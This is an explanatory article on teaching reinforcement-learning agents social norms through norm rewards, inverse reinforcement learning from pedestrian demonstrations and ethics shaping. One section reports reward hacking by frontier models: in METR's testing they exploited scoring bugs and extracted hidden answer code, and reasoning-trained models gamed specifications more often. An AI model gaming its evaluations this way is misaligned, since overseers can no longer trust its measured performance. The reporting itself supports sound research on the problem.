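# Using human demonstrations and stories to teach reinforcement-learning agents socially acceptable behaviour

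## Why an agent that maximises task reward breaks social norms

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent receives a number, called the reward, after each action and gradually shifts towards actions that bring higher rewards. Designers mostly base the reward on the task alone, such as reaching a shelf, winning a game or finishing quickly, so it does not account for social norms. An agent that maximises this reward can therefore learn behaviour that most people would find unacceptable. One line of research tries to teach agents social norms from examples of human behaviour, either recordings of people doing the task or stories that people have written about it.

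*Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016), Georgia Tech's announcement of one such project by the computer scientists Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison, describes a robot that has to pick up a prescription as quickly as possible. The robot could rob the pharmacy and run, or it could wait in line, deal politely with the pharmacist and pay. If only speed and cost count, it will learn to rob because robbery is the fastest and cheapest way to get the medicine, not because of any malice. In an interview for Science Friday's *How Do You Teach a Robot Right From Wrong?*, Riedl attributed robots' rudeness to their tendency to "super-optimize".

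### The pharmacy as a decision process

Researchers usually model such a problem as a Markov decision process. A state describes the situation at one moment, for example "third in the queue, money in hand". An action is something the agent can do in that state, such as stepping forward or handing over the money. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, and they depend only on the present state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that still matters, such as whether the agent has paid. The reward function assigns a number to each step. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward for each step that the agent has to wait for it.

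A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the usual objective, the expected discounted sum of rewards under a policy π:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The optimal policy is the one with the highest J. Training searches for this policy, and how close it gets depends on the algorithm and the environment.

Suppose the robot receives a reward of −1 for each step and 20 for returning with the medicine, with no discounting (γ = 1). Queuing and paying takes 12 steps, for a total reward of 20 − 12 = 8. Stealing takes 8 steps, for a total of 20 − 8 = 12. This is 4 more, so the optimal policy is to steal.

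The robot can also be given a norm reward, an additional number for behaving acceptably, once when it buys the medicine. If the norm reward is 3, the robot still steals, because buying yields 11 and stealing yields 12. At exactly 4 the two routes tie, and only above 4 is buying optimal. This threshold equals the number of steps that theft saves, so it depends on the length of the queue. If two more customers arrive and buying takes 14 steps, a norm reward of 5 is no longer enough, since buying yields 20 − 14 + 5 = 11. Discounting raises the threshold further. With the original queue and γ = 0.95, the gap between the routes grows to about 5.1, and a norm reward that arrives on the twelfth step would have to exceed roughly 8.9, because discounting has cut its value almost in half by then.

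### Shaping that leaves the theft optimal

Designers have long added rewards to guide an agent, a practice known as reward shaping, which was originally meant to speed up learning. An agent that is rewarded only when it gets home with the medicine may wander for a long time before it first succeeds, so designers also reward progress along the way. These extra rewards can backfire. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the theory of reward shaping, describes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, collecting the bonus on every lap.

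Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which hints are safe. The designer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and the agent receives the following extra reward for moving from s to s′:

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

When γ is 1, an agent gains shaping reward by moving to a state of higher potential and loses the same amount by moving back, so a path that returns to its starting state adds no net reward.

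Potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged because it lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount. Let Q\*(s, a) be the return that an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. Klassen's slides show that the extra reward changes this value to Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) does not depend on the action, the actions keep their ranking and the best one stays the best. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that an agent with this shaping makes the same updates as an agent without it that started from different estimates of how good each action is.

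In the pharmacy, a designer might give the state "in the queue" a potential of 6 and every other state 0. The robot gains 6 when it joins the queue and loses 6 when it leaves, so buying still earns 8 and stealing still earns 12. If the starting state has a potential of 5 instead of 0, both totals fall by 5, to 3 and 7. The difference remains 4 whatever potentials the designer gives the states along the way.

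Shaping can change which policy is best when policies end an episode in different states. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, added up the shaping rewards over an episode of N steps and found that they cancel except for γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀), the potentials of the last and first states. Every policy starts in the same state, so only the last potential can change their ranking. He gives an example with two end states, one worth 100 with a potential of 10 and one worth 0 with a potential of 1,000, in which shaping makes the worthless one preferable for any γ above 10/99. He corrects this by setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops. In the medicine example, "home with bought medicine" and "home with stolen medicine" are different end states. A designer who gave the first a potential of 5 and the second 0 would stop the theft, because buying would return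 13 and stealing 12. But that potential works as a reward of 5 for following the norm, and Grześ's correction would remove it.

Potential-based shaping cannot stop the theft, because it guarantees that the optimal policy stays the same, and that policy includes the theft. Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any other added reward may change which policy is optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends this to cases where the designer has certain kinds of knowledge about the transitions. A norm reward has to change which policy is optimal, so it cannot be potential-based and must give up that guarantee.

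The robot could then collect reward in a loop, as the circling cyclist did. If it receives a norm reward of 5 each time it joins the queue, stepping out and back in takes two steps and yields a net reward of 3. Without a discount, the robot has no reason ever to go home. Giving the reward for the purchase, which happens once, avoids this particular problem.

### How large a norm reward has to be

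*Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024), a systematic review, found that a significant number of approaches build ethics into the reward, many by adding a separate reward beside profit or efficiency and others by penalising bad conduct. Designers often set the size of these rewards and penalties by trial and error. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2021) set out to replace trial and error with a guarantee. One of their motivating cases is a robot that should buy an object and never steal it.

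One approach keeps the task reward and the ethical reward separate and multiplies the ethical reward by a weight. Some finite weight provably makes every optimal policy ethical. If a policy that breaks a norm is optimal at the current weight, raising the weight far enough makes some ethical policy beat it. Raising the weight by the largest increase that any such policy needs ensures that no norm-breaking policy is optimal. The proof requires at least one ethical policy to exist, which is the principle that "ought" implies "can".

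Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues test their method on a small grid in which garbage blocks an agent's path. The agent earns 20 for reaching its goal and loses 1 for each step that doesn't reach it. It also loses 10 in ethical reward for throwing the garbage at a second agent, and gains 10 for pushing it into a bin. When the weight on the ethical reward is below 0.24, the optimal policy is to throw the garbage at the second agent. Between 0.24 and 0.7, the optimal policy avoids hitting the second agent but doesn't use the bin, and above 0.7 it uses the bin. An agent they trained with a weight above 0.7 learned to use the bin. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025), which restates the result, notes that they choose the weight to disturb the agent's learning as little as possible.

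The theorem establishes how large the ethical reward must be, at least in environments small enough to compute. But it assumes someone has already written an ethical reward that is correct in every state, and nobody has done this for most norms.

### Score-seeking in trained models

AI models trained on a great deal of human text can still break a norm to get a higher score, even when they can state that norm. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, describes models from several developers that got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or subverting the set-up of the task. When METR's staff asked the same models about such strategies, their answers disavowed them and showed awareness that users would not want them.

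By June 2026 the problem had become large enough to spoil a measurement. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains as the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) ran its software tasks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same agent set-up. Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR normally counts such runs as failures, which gives a horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours, and throwing them out gives 71 hours with an interval from 13 to 11,400. METR regards none of these as a robust measurement.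 It also thinks that the prompts and the wording of the tasks influence how often a model cheats, so the rate is not a fixed trait of the model. (OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR writes that it changed no conclusions as a result.)

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) has the most direct evidence on whether training on rewards causes this behaviour. It defines specification gaming as taking an action that scores well but that neither developers nor users intended, and it tests models in eight settings where this is possible. In the setting closest to the pharmacy example, a model has to record sales on the last day of a quarter. The valid sales fall short of its quota, and its emails offer chances to log invalid ones, such as a colleague's sale as its own. All the frontier models tested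 gamed the specification at least some of the time in most settings.

In each of four pairs of openly available models, the version trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning cheated more often than the version from before that training, by between 32% and 170%. The rise averaged 301% in coding settings and 43% elsewhere, which is consistent with the training data including coding problems. Some of the increase may reflect greater ability, since the earlier models sometimes could not get far enough in the harder settings to cheat.

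Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tried to remedy this by explicitly telling the model not to exploit particular features of the environment. The rate of exploitation fell substantially but did not reach zero.

### Why a list of forbidden acts fails

The same remedy for the pharmacy robot would be a penalty for robbery. Suppose the designer sets the penalty at 10 and the robot has two more options that nobody thought of.

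| Route | Steps | Return without penalty | Return with a penalty of 10 for robbery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rob the pharmacy | 8 | 12 | 2 |
| Take the medicine from another customer's bag | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| Push to the front, then pay | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Queue and pay | 12 | 8 | 8 |

The robot now steals from a customer. If the designer forbids that too, it jumps the queue. The robot always takes the highest-reward option that isn't forbidden, so it waits in line only once the designer has forbidden every shortcut that earns more reward. Listing those shortcuts is tedious in a grid with four routes and hopeless in a town. Riedl and Harrison (2016) start from this problem in *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents*, the workshop paper behind the Georgia Tech announcement. They argue that an agent should learn values because programmers can hardly list them all.

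Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis on agents that comply with norms, notes that norms vary with culture and situation, and that some are never written down because they emerge through repeated interaction. Norms also have exceptions, and the exceptions have exceptions. A customer may go ahead of the queue if she is about to faint, but perhaps not if the person in front of her is worse off. Alcaraz expects that finding the reasons that suspend or reinstate a norm may be harder than writing down the norm itself. An agent can also exploit exceptions. A robot with the rule "wait while anyone is ahead of you" might earn more reward by setting off the fire alarm to clear the queue. Alcaraz uses the term "norm avoidance" for agents that game the norms themselves, and his tests include cases in which the agent can bring about the condition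 that switches a norm off.

Anyone can read explicit rules, and a logical system can derive from them what an agent ought to do in cases that nobody spelled out. Learned behaviour handles messy environments better, but Alcaraz stresses that there is no guarantee of what exactly the agent has learned. His own design combines rules and learning. A list of rules seems a reasonable place to start for traffic law, which legislatures have already written down, but much of what happens in a pharmacy queue is not covered by any such text.

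### What people do, what they approve of, and what is right

If an agent has to learn social norms from people, it matters what data is collected from them. A social norm is a shared expectation about how to behave in a situation, such as waiting in line, and it can differ from what people usually do. A camera in a pharmacy would record a lot of orderly queuing, which is both common and approved. It would also record customers taking phone calls at the counter while others wait, which is common but which few people like. It might never record someone giving up their place to a stranger in pain, though almost everybody would approve.

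Approval also differs from moral rightness. If a town's pharmacists serve one ethnic group last, and most residents expect them to, the town has an unjust social norm. Someone who breaks into a closed pharmacy to get insulin for a dying neighbour violates a norm against theft, but many people would defend the act. An agent that had learned the town's expectations perfectly would serve the ethnic group last and refuse to break in for the insulin.

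The literature often moves between what is usual, what is socially approved and what is ethical without distinguishing them. Georgia Tech's announcement treats "human values" and "socially appropriate behavior" as much the same thing. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues define an ethical policy as one that scores best on the ethical reward, so it can be no more ethical than the person who set the reward values. In the Science Friday interview, Riedl moves from the usual to the approved when he says that artificial intelligence picks out whatever recurs most, and that in a culture's stories this tends to be the values the culture cherishes. He grants that anti-heroes exist but says they are a vast minority. His argument is plausible for queuing but less clear for theft or revenge, which are common in fiction, and he offers no count.

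People can convey a norm by example in broadly three ways: demonstrations, stories and judgements. A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states and actions from a person doing the task. It is already in the agent's own terms and captures both good and bad habits, but a demonstration of someone queuing and paying contains no information about robbery. Stories are easier to collect and can cover rare events, and their writers have at least chosen what to include. Riedl and Harrison's Quixote system turns stories into reward. However, somebody has to connect words such as "she waited her turn" with actions the agent can take. To give a judgement, a person looks at behaviour, possibly the agent's own, and says whether it is acceptable or which of two examples is better. Judgements come closest to approval and can cover acts that no demonstrator would perform. In the MACHIAVELLI benchmark,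 for example, labels mark harmful acts in text adventure games. But a person, or a program standing in for one, has to see an act such as theft and mark it as unacceptable.

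## Inverse reinforcement learning for robots among pedestrians

Robots that move among people need to follow pedestrian norms, such as keeping to one side of a path, leaving others some space and not walking between two people who are talking. Few people could put numbers on these norms, but almost anyone can demonstrate them by steering a robot politely down a corridor. Roboticists call this problem social navigation and have long used it to test whether a machine can learn norms from demonstrations.

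### Copying the demonstrator

The simplest method is behaviour cloning, which needs no reward. A researcher records which action a person takes in each state and trains a model to output that action in that state.

Errors in behavioural cloning compound because each action affects which state comes next. Demonstrators mostly stay on good paths, so the recordings contain few examples of recovering from a bad one. A cloned robot that drifts half a metre towards a wall is in a state that no demonstrator visited, so its next action is more likely to be wrong and may take it even closer to the wall.

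Suppose a cloned policy makes an error on 1% of its steps while on a familiar path, and never returns to the path after its first error. Over a walk of 100 steps, it will spend an average of about 37 steps off course, compared with 1 step if it recovered immediately from every error. On short walks, doubling the length roughly quadruples the time off course, from about 0.5 steps in a walk of 10 to about 2 in a walk of 20.

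Cloning can also average incompatible demonstrations. If half the demonstrators pass a person on the left and half on the right, a model trained to minimise squared error will predict the average of the two paths, which runs straight into the person.

In *Socially CompliAnt Navigation Dataset (SCAND)*, Karnan, Nair and colleagues (2022) tried cloning on a large set of demonstrations. Four people, including Karnan and Nair, steered a four-legged robot and a wheeled one by joystick around the University of Texas at Austin. They recorded 138 trajectories, covering 25 miles in 8.7 hours, on busy pavements, inside buildings and near the football stadium on two game days. The robot crosses a standing queue in six of the trajectories.

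The demonstrators' styles differed enough that a classifier given ten seconds of sensor data and joystick commands could tell which of two people was driving along the same road 74.48% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Karnan and colleagues conclude that there is more than one socially compliant way through a scene. That is surely true, but the classifier may have relied on how each person handled the joystick rather than how they treated pedestrians.

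The cloned policy received two seconds of laser scans and motion data. It also received the route and speeds proposed by move_base, a standard navigation program with no social rules. It learned to predict the demonstrator's path over the next ten metres and the joystick commands. On test data, the average gap between its predicted path and the demonstrated one was 0.26, against 1.25 for move_base alone. (The measure is the Hausdorff distance, which is the furthest that either path strays from the other.)

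Fourteen people then met the four-legged robot indoors, once while standing in its way and once while walking towards it. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave the cloned policy 4.39 for being considerate and 4.71 for how safe they felt, compared with 2.86 and 2.89 for move_base. However, move_base was not designed to be considerate, so it is a weak baseline. Each encounter also involved only one person and about ten metres of travel, so errors had little chance to accumulate. Karnan and colleagues expect the harder scenes in their dataset to need better algorithms.

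### Inferring a reward instead

Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward that would explain the demonstrated behaviour, and the agent then learns a policy from that reward. The reward can guide the robot even in states that no demonstrator visited. For example, if the reward is lower near walls, a robot that has drifted towards one can increase its reward by steering away.

A year after the theorem on potential-based shaping, Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which rewards make a given policy optimal. Let R(s) be the reward in state s, and let V(s) be the discounted reward that the demonstrator can expect from s onwards. The demonstrated policy π is optimal if its action in every state leads to next states that are, on average, at least as valuable as those that any other action leads to. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*,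 a set of lecture slides, writes this as

Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) for every state s and action a,

where the sums run over the possible next states s′ and P is the probability of reaching each one. V is itself a weighted sum of the rewards R, so the condition amounts to a list of linear inequalities that R has to satisfy.

Far too many reward functions make the demonstrated behaviour optimal. A reward of zero everywhere does, because every policy is then optimal. Doubling a suitable reward or adding potential-based shaping to it produces another, because neither change alters the optimal policy.

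In a university lecture, Martin calls inverse reinforcement learning ill-posed and adds that it assumes an optimal expert. It also assumes that researchers know the expert's whole policy, when they usually have only some trajectories. One early remedy was to pick the reward under which the demonstrated action beats the second-best action by the widest margin. This yields a single answer, but the demonstrations give no evidence that the margin should be wide.

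In 2004, Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, narrowed the search by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features:

R(s) = θ₁f₁(s) + θ₂f₂(s) + …

A feature is anything the designer can measure, such as metres walked or conversations interrupted. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, a policy's expected reward depends only on the weights and the policy's expected feature totals. A robot whose totals match the demonstrator's on average therefore gets the same expected reward as the demonstrator whatever the true weights are, so nobody needs to know them.

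Different behaviours can match the same totals. A robot that has to travel 5 metres on average could always take a 5-metre route or alternate between routes of 4 and 6 metres. In *Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kretzschmar, Spies and colleagues (2016) describe how Ziebart and colleagues resolved this in 2008. Of all the probability distributions over trajectories that match the demonstrated totals, Ziebart's method chooses the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that spreads probability most evenly. This adds no preference beyond those the totals require.

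When the robot's actions have predictable results, solving this constrained problem gives every trajectory τ the probability

P(τ) = exp(θ · f(τ)) / Z(θ).

Here f(τ) is the list of feature totals along the trajectory, θ · f(τ) is their weighted sum, which is the trajectory's reward, and Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ · f(τ)) over all trajectories, which makes the probabilities sum to 1. Each extra unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. Demonstrators in this model usually take good routes but occasionally take poor ones.

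Fitting the weights means making the demonstrations as probable as possible. If f_D is the average of the demonstrated feature totals, the average log-probability of the demonstrations is θ · f_D − log Z(θ). The slope of log Z(θ) is the feature totals that the model expects, so the gradient is

∇L(θ) = f_D − E_θ[f],

the demonstrated totals minus the expected ones. If demonstrators interrupt fewer conversations than the model predicts, the next update lowers the weight on interruptions. The updates stop when the totals match. Kretzschmar and colleagues write the same model in terms of costs, which reverses the signs.

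### One scene and many rewards

The maximum-entropy method settles on a single distribution over trajectories, but several sets of weights can produce that distribution. Suppose two people are talking in a corridor. A robot can walk 4 metres between them or 6 metres around them, and demonstrators go around 9 times in 10. Let w be the cost of a metre and c the cost of an interruption. Walking between them costs 4w + c and going around costs 6w. The model then gives the odds of going around as exp(c − 2w), and these have to equal 9, so

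c − 2w = ln 9 ≈ 2.2.

At w = 0.5, c is about 3.2, and at w = 1 it is about 4.2. Both pairs fit the demonstrations perfectly, as does every other pair on this line, but the choice of pair matters when the robot goes somewhere else. The table gives the chance that it takes the longer route in three scenes.

| Cost per metre (w) | Cost per interruption (c) | Around the talkers, 6 m instead of 4 m | Around the talkers, 9 m instead of 4 m | Empty corridor, 6 m instead of 4 m |
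|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.88 | 0.44 | 90% | 99% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 90% | 67% | 27% |
| 1 | 4.2 | 90% | 31% | 12% |

Plain gradient updates that start with both costs at zero end up at exactly the values in the first row, even though its negative distance cost rewards the robot for walking further. At the start, the model takes each route half the time, so it averages 5 metres and 0.5 interruptions per walk. Demonstrators average 5.8 metres and 0.1 interruptions. The update therefore raises the cost of interruptions above zero, but it also lowers the cost of distance below zero, by twice as much. The resulting robot is polite to the two talkers, but it also takes the longer route 85% of the time when nobody is there.

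A second scene of a different length can determine both c and w. If going around takes 9 metres and demonstrators do it two-thirds of the time, then c − 5w = ln 2 ≈ 0.7. Subtracting this from the first equation gives 3w ≈ 1.5, so w is about 0.5 and c about 3.2. This works only if the demonstrators weigh distance and interruptions the same way in both places, which they might not if one group is late for a train.

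### Learning from recorded pedestrians

Kretzschmar and colleagues applied the maximum-entropy method to people walking past each other. Their features include travel time, speed, acceleration, closeness to obstacles and other people, the side on which two people pass, and whether someone walks through a group. With these features, the model can learn from examples a local habit of passing on the right, or how strongly people avoid splitting up a conversation.

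Each trajectory in their model describes how everyone in the scene moves. The expected feature totals are therefore averages over all the ways these people could move together. There are far too many to list, so the researchers estimate the averages from samples. They sample separately for each combination of sides on which people can pass, because hardly any likely path lies between passing on the left and passing on the right. This also prevents the blending of left and right passes that sends a robot trained by behavioural cloning into the person ahead.

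The researchers used two datasets. In the first, four people walked between numbered places in an area of about 11 by 8 metres for an hour. At each stop they had to read and memorise newspaper articles, to keep their minds off how they walked. This produced 81 encounters. The second has 71 encounters from 12 minutes at a hotel entrance. On encounters held back from training, the model predicted people's positions more accurately than two standard models of crowd motion and an earlier version of the researchers' method.

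Ten people then watched 40 animated encounters each and judged whether a human or a program had produced the movement. They judged 79% of the real recordings to be human, compared with 68% of the encounters from the learned model, 40% from the earlier version and 35% from the social forces model, which describes pedestrians as particles under forces of attraction and repulsion. The learned movement therefore looked fairly human, though moving like a human does not guarantee that a robot behaves politely.

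Kretzschmar and colleagues also compared their policy with a conventional route planner in a simulation that replayed two recorded pedestrians. When the planner had to keep 0.8 metres away from people, it found no path in 60% of time steps and had to stop. With a minimum distance of 0.2 metres it kept moving, but its closest approach to a pedestrian averaged 0.16 metres. The learned policy never got stuck, and its closest approach averaged 0.34 metres.

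All of this depends on the designer's list of features. *Learning Early Social Maneuvers for Enhanced Social Navigation* (2024) points out that when features are predefined, the designer's assumptions enter through the features instead of the reward. A robot with no feature for groups of people cannot learn that splitting a group is rude, however many polite demonstrations it gets.

Fahad, Chen and Guo, in *Learning How Pedestrians Navigate*, replaced the weighted sum with a neural network fitted to a large public dataset of pedestrian trajectories. A network can represent rewards that a simple weighted sum cannot, but more rewards then fit the same data. Baghi and Dudek (2021), in *Sample Efficient Social Navigation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learned from pedestrian trajectories without knowing which actions had produced them, and cut training time by reusing stored experience.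 *Learning Implicit Social Navigation Behavior using Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses a neural network to represent the reward.

Suitable data is still scarce. *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025), a survey published that December, finds that no existing dataset fully supports end-to-end training of a social navigation policy with deep reinforcement learning, because real recordings are too few and too uniform and simulated ones are not realistic enough. The survey recommends combining the two, with simulation for scale and human demonstrations for social behaviour. It also lists the lack of logs pairing actions with rewards as a weakness of SCAND, but people steering a robot don't produce rewards, which is why inverse reinforcement learning is used to infer them.

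### Norm terms that designers write themselves

Kou, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *RLSLM*, did without demonstrations of the task and put a formula for discomfort into the reward. The formula and its constants come from earlier psychological experiments. The discomfort that a robot causes a person is

F = I_robot × I_person / d²,

where d is the distance between them and each I measures how strongly one party affects the space around it, which is more in the direction it faces. With the published constants, a spot straight in front of a person is about 40% more uncomfortable than one equally far behind, other things being equal. Doubling the distance cuts the discomfort to a quarter.

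At each step the robot gains reward for getting closer to its goal, loses 1 for the energy it uses, and loses half of the total discomfort it causes, on a scale where each person contributes at most 1. (The paper prints the discomfort term with a plus sign, but the robot's detours make sense only if the term is a penalty.)

Thirty students and staff wore virtual-reality headsets and stood in the place of a bystander while the robot walked past. They rated their comfort from 1 to 5 in 49 usable scenes. The new policy averaged 4.21, which is 1.12 more than the better of two rule-based methods. Kou and colleagues did not compare it with a policy learned from demonstrations, so the result does not show that a formula works better than learning from examples.

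The formula makes it easy to see what each part contributes. In 42 scenes with one person in the way, the full policy passed in front of the person 5 times, compared with 23 times without the part that depends on which way the person faces.

The designers still had to choose how heavily to weigh discomfort against a longer path. With a weight of 0, the robot took the shortest path. At 2 it was overly cautious, and they settled on 0.5. Demonstrations in several scenes could have determined this weight, just as they determine the costs in the corridor.

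In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination* (July 2026), Yang, Liu and colleagues started from human data and then wrote the norms by hand. In their game, one player controls a pedestrian and another a vehicle on paths that cross, and each can only change speed. Players lose points for changing speed and earn 50 for crossing first. A collision erases both scores and deducts 100 points from the vehicle and 150 from the pedestrian.

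Ninety-six people played 3,456 games. Yang and colleagues compared the good games with the bad ones and derived three principles of coordination: the outcome should become predictable early, one player should press on while the other yields, and the player with the better starting position should usually go first.

They then used reinforcement learning to train two agents. The first received only a task reward, based on progress, its own expected score and the predicted risk of a collision. The second also received norm rewards. It lost reward when the outcome stayed uncertain for long, when both players pressed on, or when both held back, and it gained reward when the players' joint prospects improved.

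By the end of training, the collision probability was about 0.15 for the agent with only the task reward and about 0.05 for the agent with norm rewards. In a tournament of ten policies, the task-reward agent earned a fairly high score for itself but a notably lower total for both players. Like the robot that robs the pharmacy, it did well at others' expense. The agent with norm rewards ranked first on both its own score and the total.

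Some of the second agent's safety may come from caution rather than from the norm rewards, because its reward also put twice as much weight on the risk of a collision (0.030 against 0.015) and less weight on progress. Both agents played only against other policies, not against people.

Yang and colleagues tested a related agent in games with 24 people. They put the three principles into a language model's prompt and trained a small network, fast enough for live play, to copy the model's decisions. The combined score of the network and its human partner was nearly four times the score with a network copied from the same model without the principles, and 43% higher than the score of two humans playing together.

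Networks that copied human players did worse in the tournament. Yang and colleagues go too far in concluding from this that imitating trajectories cannot recover the logic of human coordination, because the network that did best with people was also trained by imitation. It copied a prompted language model, and the principles in the prompt came from the same human games. Yang and colleagues also did not try to infer a reward from those games. They added a comparison between successes and failures, which they could make because every game had a score.

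### Demonstrators who make mistakes

Ng and Russell's condition assumes that the demonstrator acts optimally, so a single mistake can rule out the true reward. The maximum-entropy model allows for mistakes because it makes low-reward trajectories unlikely rather than impossible, but it does not distinguish mistakes from deliberate choices.

In the corridor, 10 walks in 100 go between the talkers. Suppose the demonstrator didn't notice the conversation in 5 of them. Of the 95 walks in which the demonstrator did notice, 90 went around the talkers and 5 went between them, so c − 2w should be ln 18, or about 2.9, instead of 2.2. With w at 0.5, the penalty c for an interruption should be 3.9, but the model's estimate is 3.2.

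Lapses that all demonstrators share do more damage. If everyone is looking at a phone, they will walk through many conversations, and the robot will learn a low penalty for interrupting. Perfect behaviour causes a different problem. If demonstrators always go around conversations, no finite penalty fits exactly, and the updates keep increasing c without limit. This is one reason some methods infer a hard constraint from such demonstrations.

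Removing bad demonstrations can make a network perform worse. In the pedestrian-vehicle study, a network that copied only the smoothest human games did worse than one that copied all of them, including those that ended in collisions. Yang and colleagues think the first network never learned to recover when coordination began to fail. Behaviour cloning already has this weakness, and selecting for good behaviour made it worse.

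Demonstrations can also teach behaviour that suits one place but not another. Karnan and colleagues warn that their data comes from a single city, Austin, and may carry habits such as keeping to the right and overtaking on the left. A robot that learned these habits would get in people's way where pedestrians keep left.

### Crowds that react to the robot

The two talkers in the corridor stand still, but most pedestrians respond to a robot, and its best path depends on how they respond. Kretzschmar and colleagues therefore predict everyone's path together, including the robot's own. The robot then follows its part of the most likely joint movement. In one test, two people walking side by side blocked a hallway. A robotic wheelchair using the learned model predicted that they would make room, so it kept going, and they moved aside. In another, a pedestrian insisted on passing an obstacle on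 the side that the model had rated as unlikely. The wheelchair, which replans five times a second, changed its route and gave way.

The joint prediction assumes that people cooperate. Kretzschmar and colleagues accept that this assumption would fail in an evacuation, where each person tries to get out first. A model trained on pedestrians alone also assumes that people treat a robot as they treat each other. Recordings of a robot steered by a person avoid that second assumption, but in SCAND the operator walked about two metres behind the robot, and pedestrians may be more patient with a robot accompanied by a person.

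Pedestrians may also change their behaviour as they get used to the robot. If a delivery robot always yields, regular passers-by may stop making room for it, and the robot will meet situations that the demonstrations do not contain. The inferred reward function could still be right while the predictions of how people move are out of date.

Only tests with people who are free to respond can reveal this. Kou and colleagues had bystanders stand still while the robot followed a path computed in advance. Yang and colleagues tested language models against recorded players for only two seconds at a time, because recorded players cannot react. People could respond in Yang and colleagues' live games and in the trial where 14 people met the SCAND robot, but neither experiment followed the same people for days or weeks.

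## Combining demonstrated norms with a task reward in simulated games

In the corridor example, one scene could not determine the penalties for both distance and an interruption, but a designer who already knew one could have worked out the other. Games and simulations are convenient because the designer already has the task reward, the score, and only has to infer the norm from human behaviour.

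### Rewarding an agent for acting as people do

Recording people doing exactly the agent's task is expensive. To train a supermarket robot, a designer would have to record many people shopping, whereas recordings of people walking around a shopping district on their own errands are much easier to get. Wu and Lin (2017), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, propose using this cheaper data. They assume that most people behave ethically whatever they are trying to do, so a robot can learn from these recordings not to knock anyone over, even if it learns nothing about shopping.

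Their method, ethics shaping, first estimates a human policy from the recordings. Let n(s, a) be the number of times that people took action a in state s. When the data contains only examples of what people did, Wu and Lin's formula reduces to

P_H(a | s) ∝ (C / (1 − C))ⁿ⁽ˢ,ᵃ⁾,

where C is the confidence placed in each recorded choice. They set C to 0.95, so each extra recording of an action multiplies its odds by 19. If people in some state walked around a baby three times and stepped over it once, the human policy favours walking around by 19² = 361 to 1.

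The agent has its own policy P_Q, which makes an action more probable the more reward the agent expects from it. The norm reward for an action depends on how the two policies compare:

- If people almost never take the action and the agent takes it more often than they do, the agent receives a penalty of c_n × D.
- If people usually take the action and the agent takes it less often than they do, the agent receives a bonus of c_p × D.
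- Otherwise the norm reward is zero.

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies in that state. It is zero when they are identical and grows as they differ more. The designer chooses the multipliers c_n and c_p and the thresholds for "almost never" and "usually".

Because D depends on the agent's current policy, the penalty shrinks as the agent improves. Suppose queueing and robbing the pharmacy are the only two options, and all three recorded customers queued. D is about 7.6 when the agent robs 90% of the time and about 0.56 when it robs 10% of the time. With c_n at 1, the penalty at first outweighs the 4 that theft saves, but not once theft is rare, so the agent may drift back towards robbery. A larger c_n reduces the problem. Wu and Lin tuned both multipliers and reported the best runs.

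The human policy also depends on the difference between counts, not their ratio. If 51 people pass a fountain on the left and 49 on the right, the odds are again 361 to 1, and the agent may lose reward for passing on the right. The formula comes from earlier work that assumed a single best action in each state, which is a poor assumption for pedestrians. A harmless action can also look forbidden because nobody happened to take it. Wu and Lin therefore want recordings of people with many different aims, so that any harmless action is likely to appear somewhere.

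They tested the method in three simulations. In the first, a robot crosses a room of 10 by 10 squares to fetch milk. It earns 20 for reaching the milk and loses 1 for each earlier step. There are 16 babies in the room, five of them crying. Entering a crying baby's square comforts the baby, while entering a quiet baby's square hurts it, but neither affects the task reward. There are 48,620 shortest routes, each 18 steps long, so the robot can often treat the babies better without walking any further.

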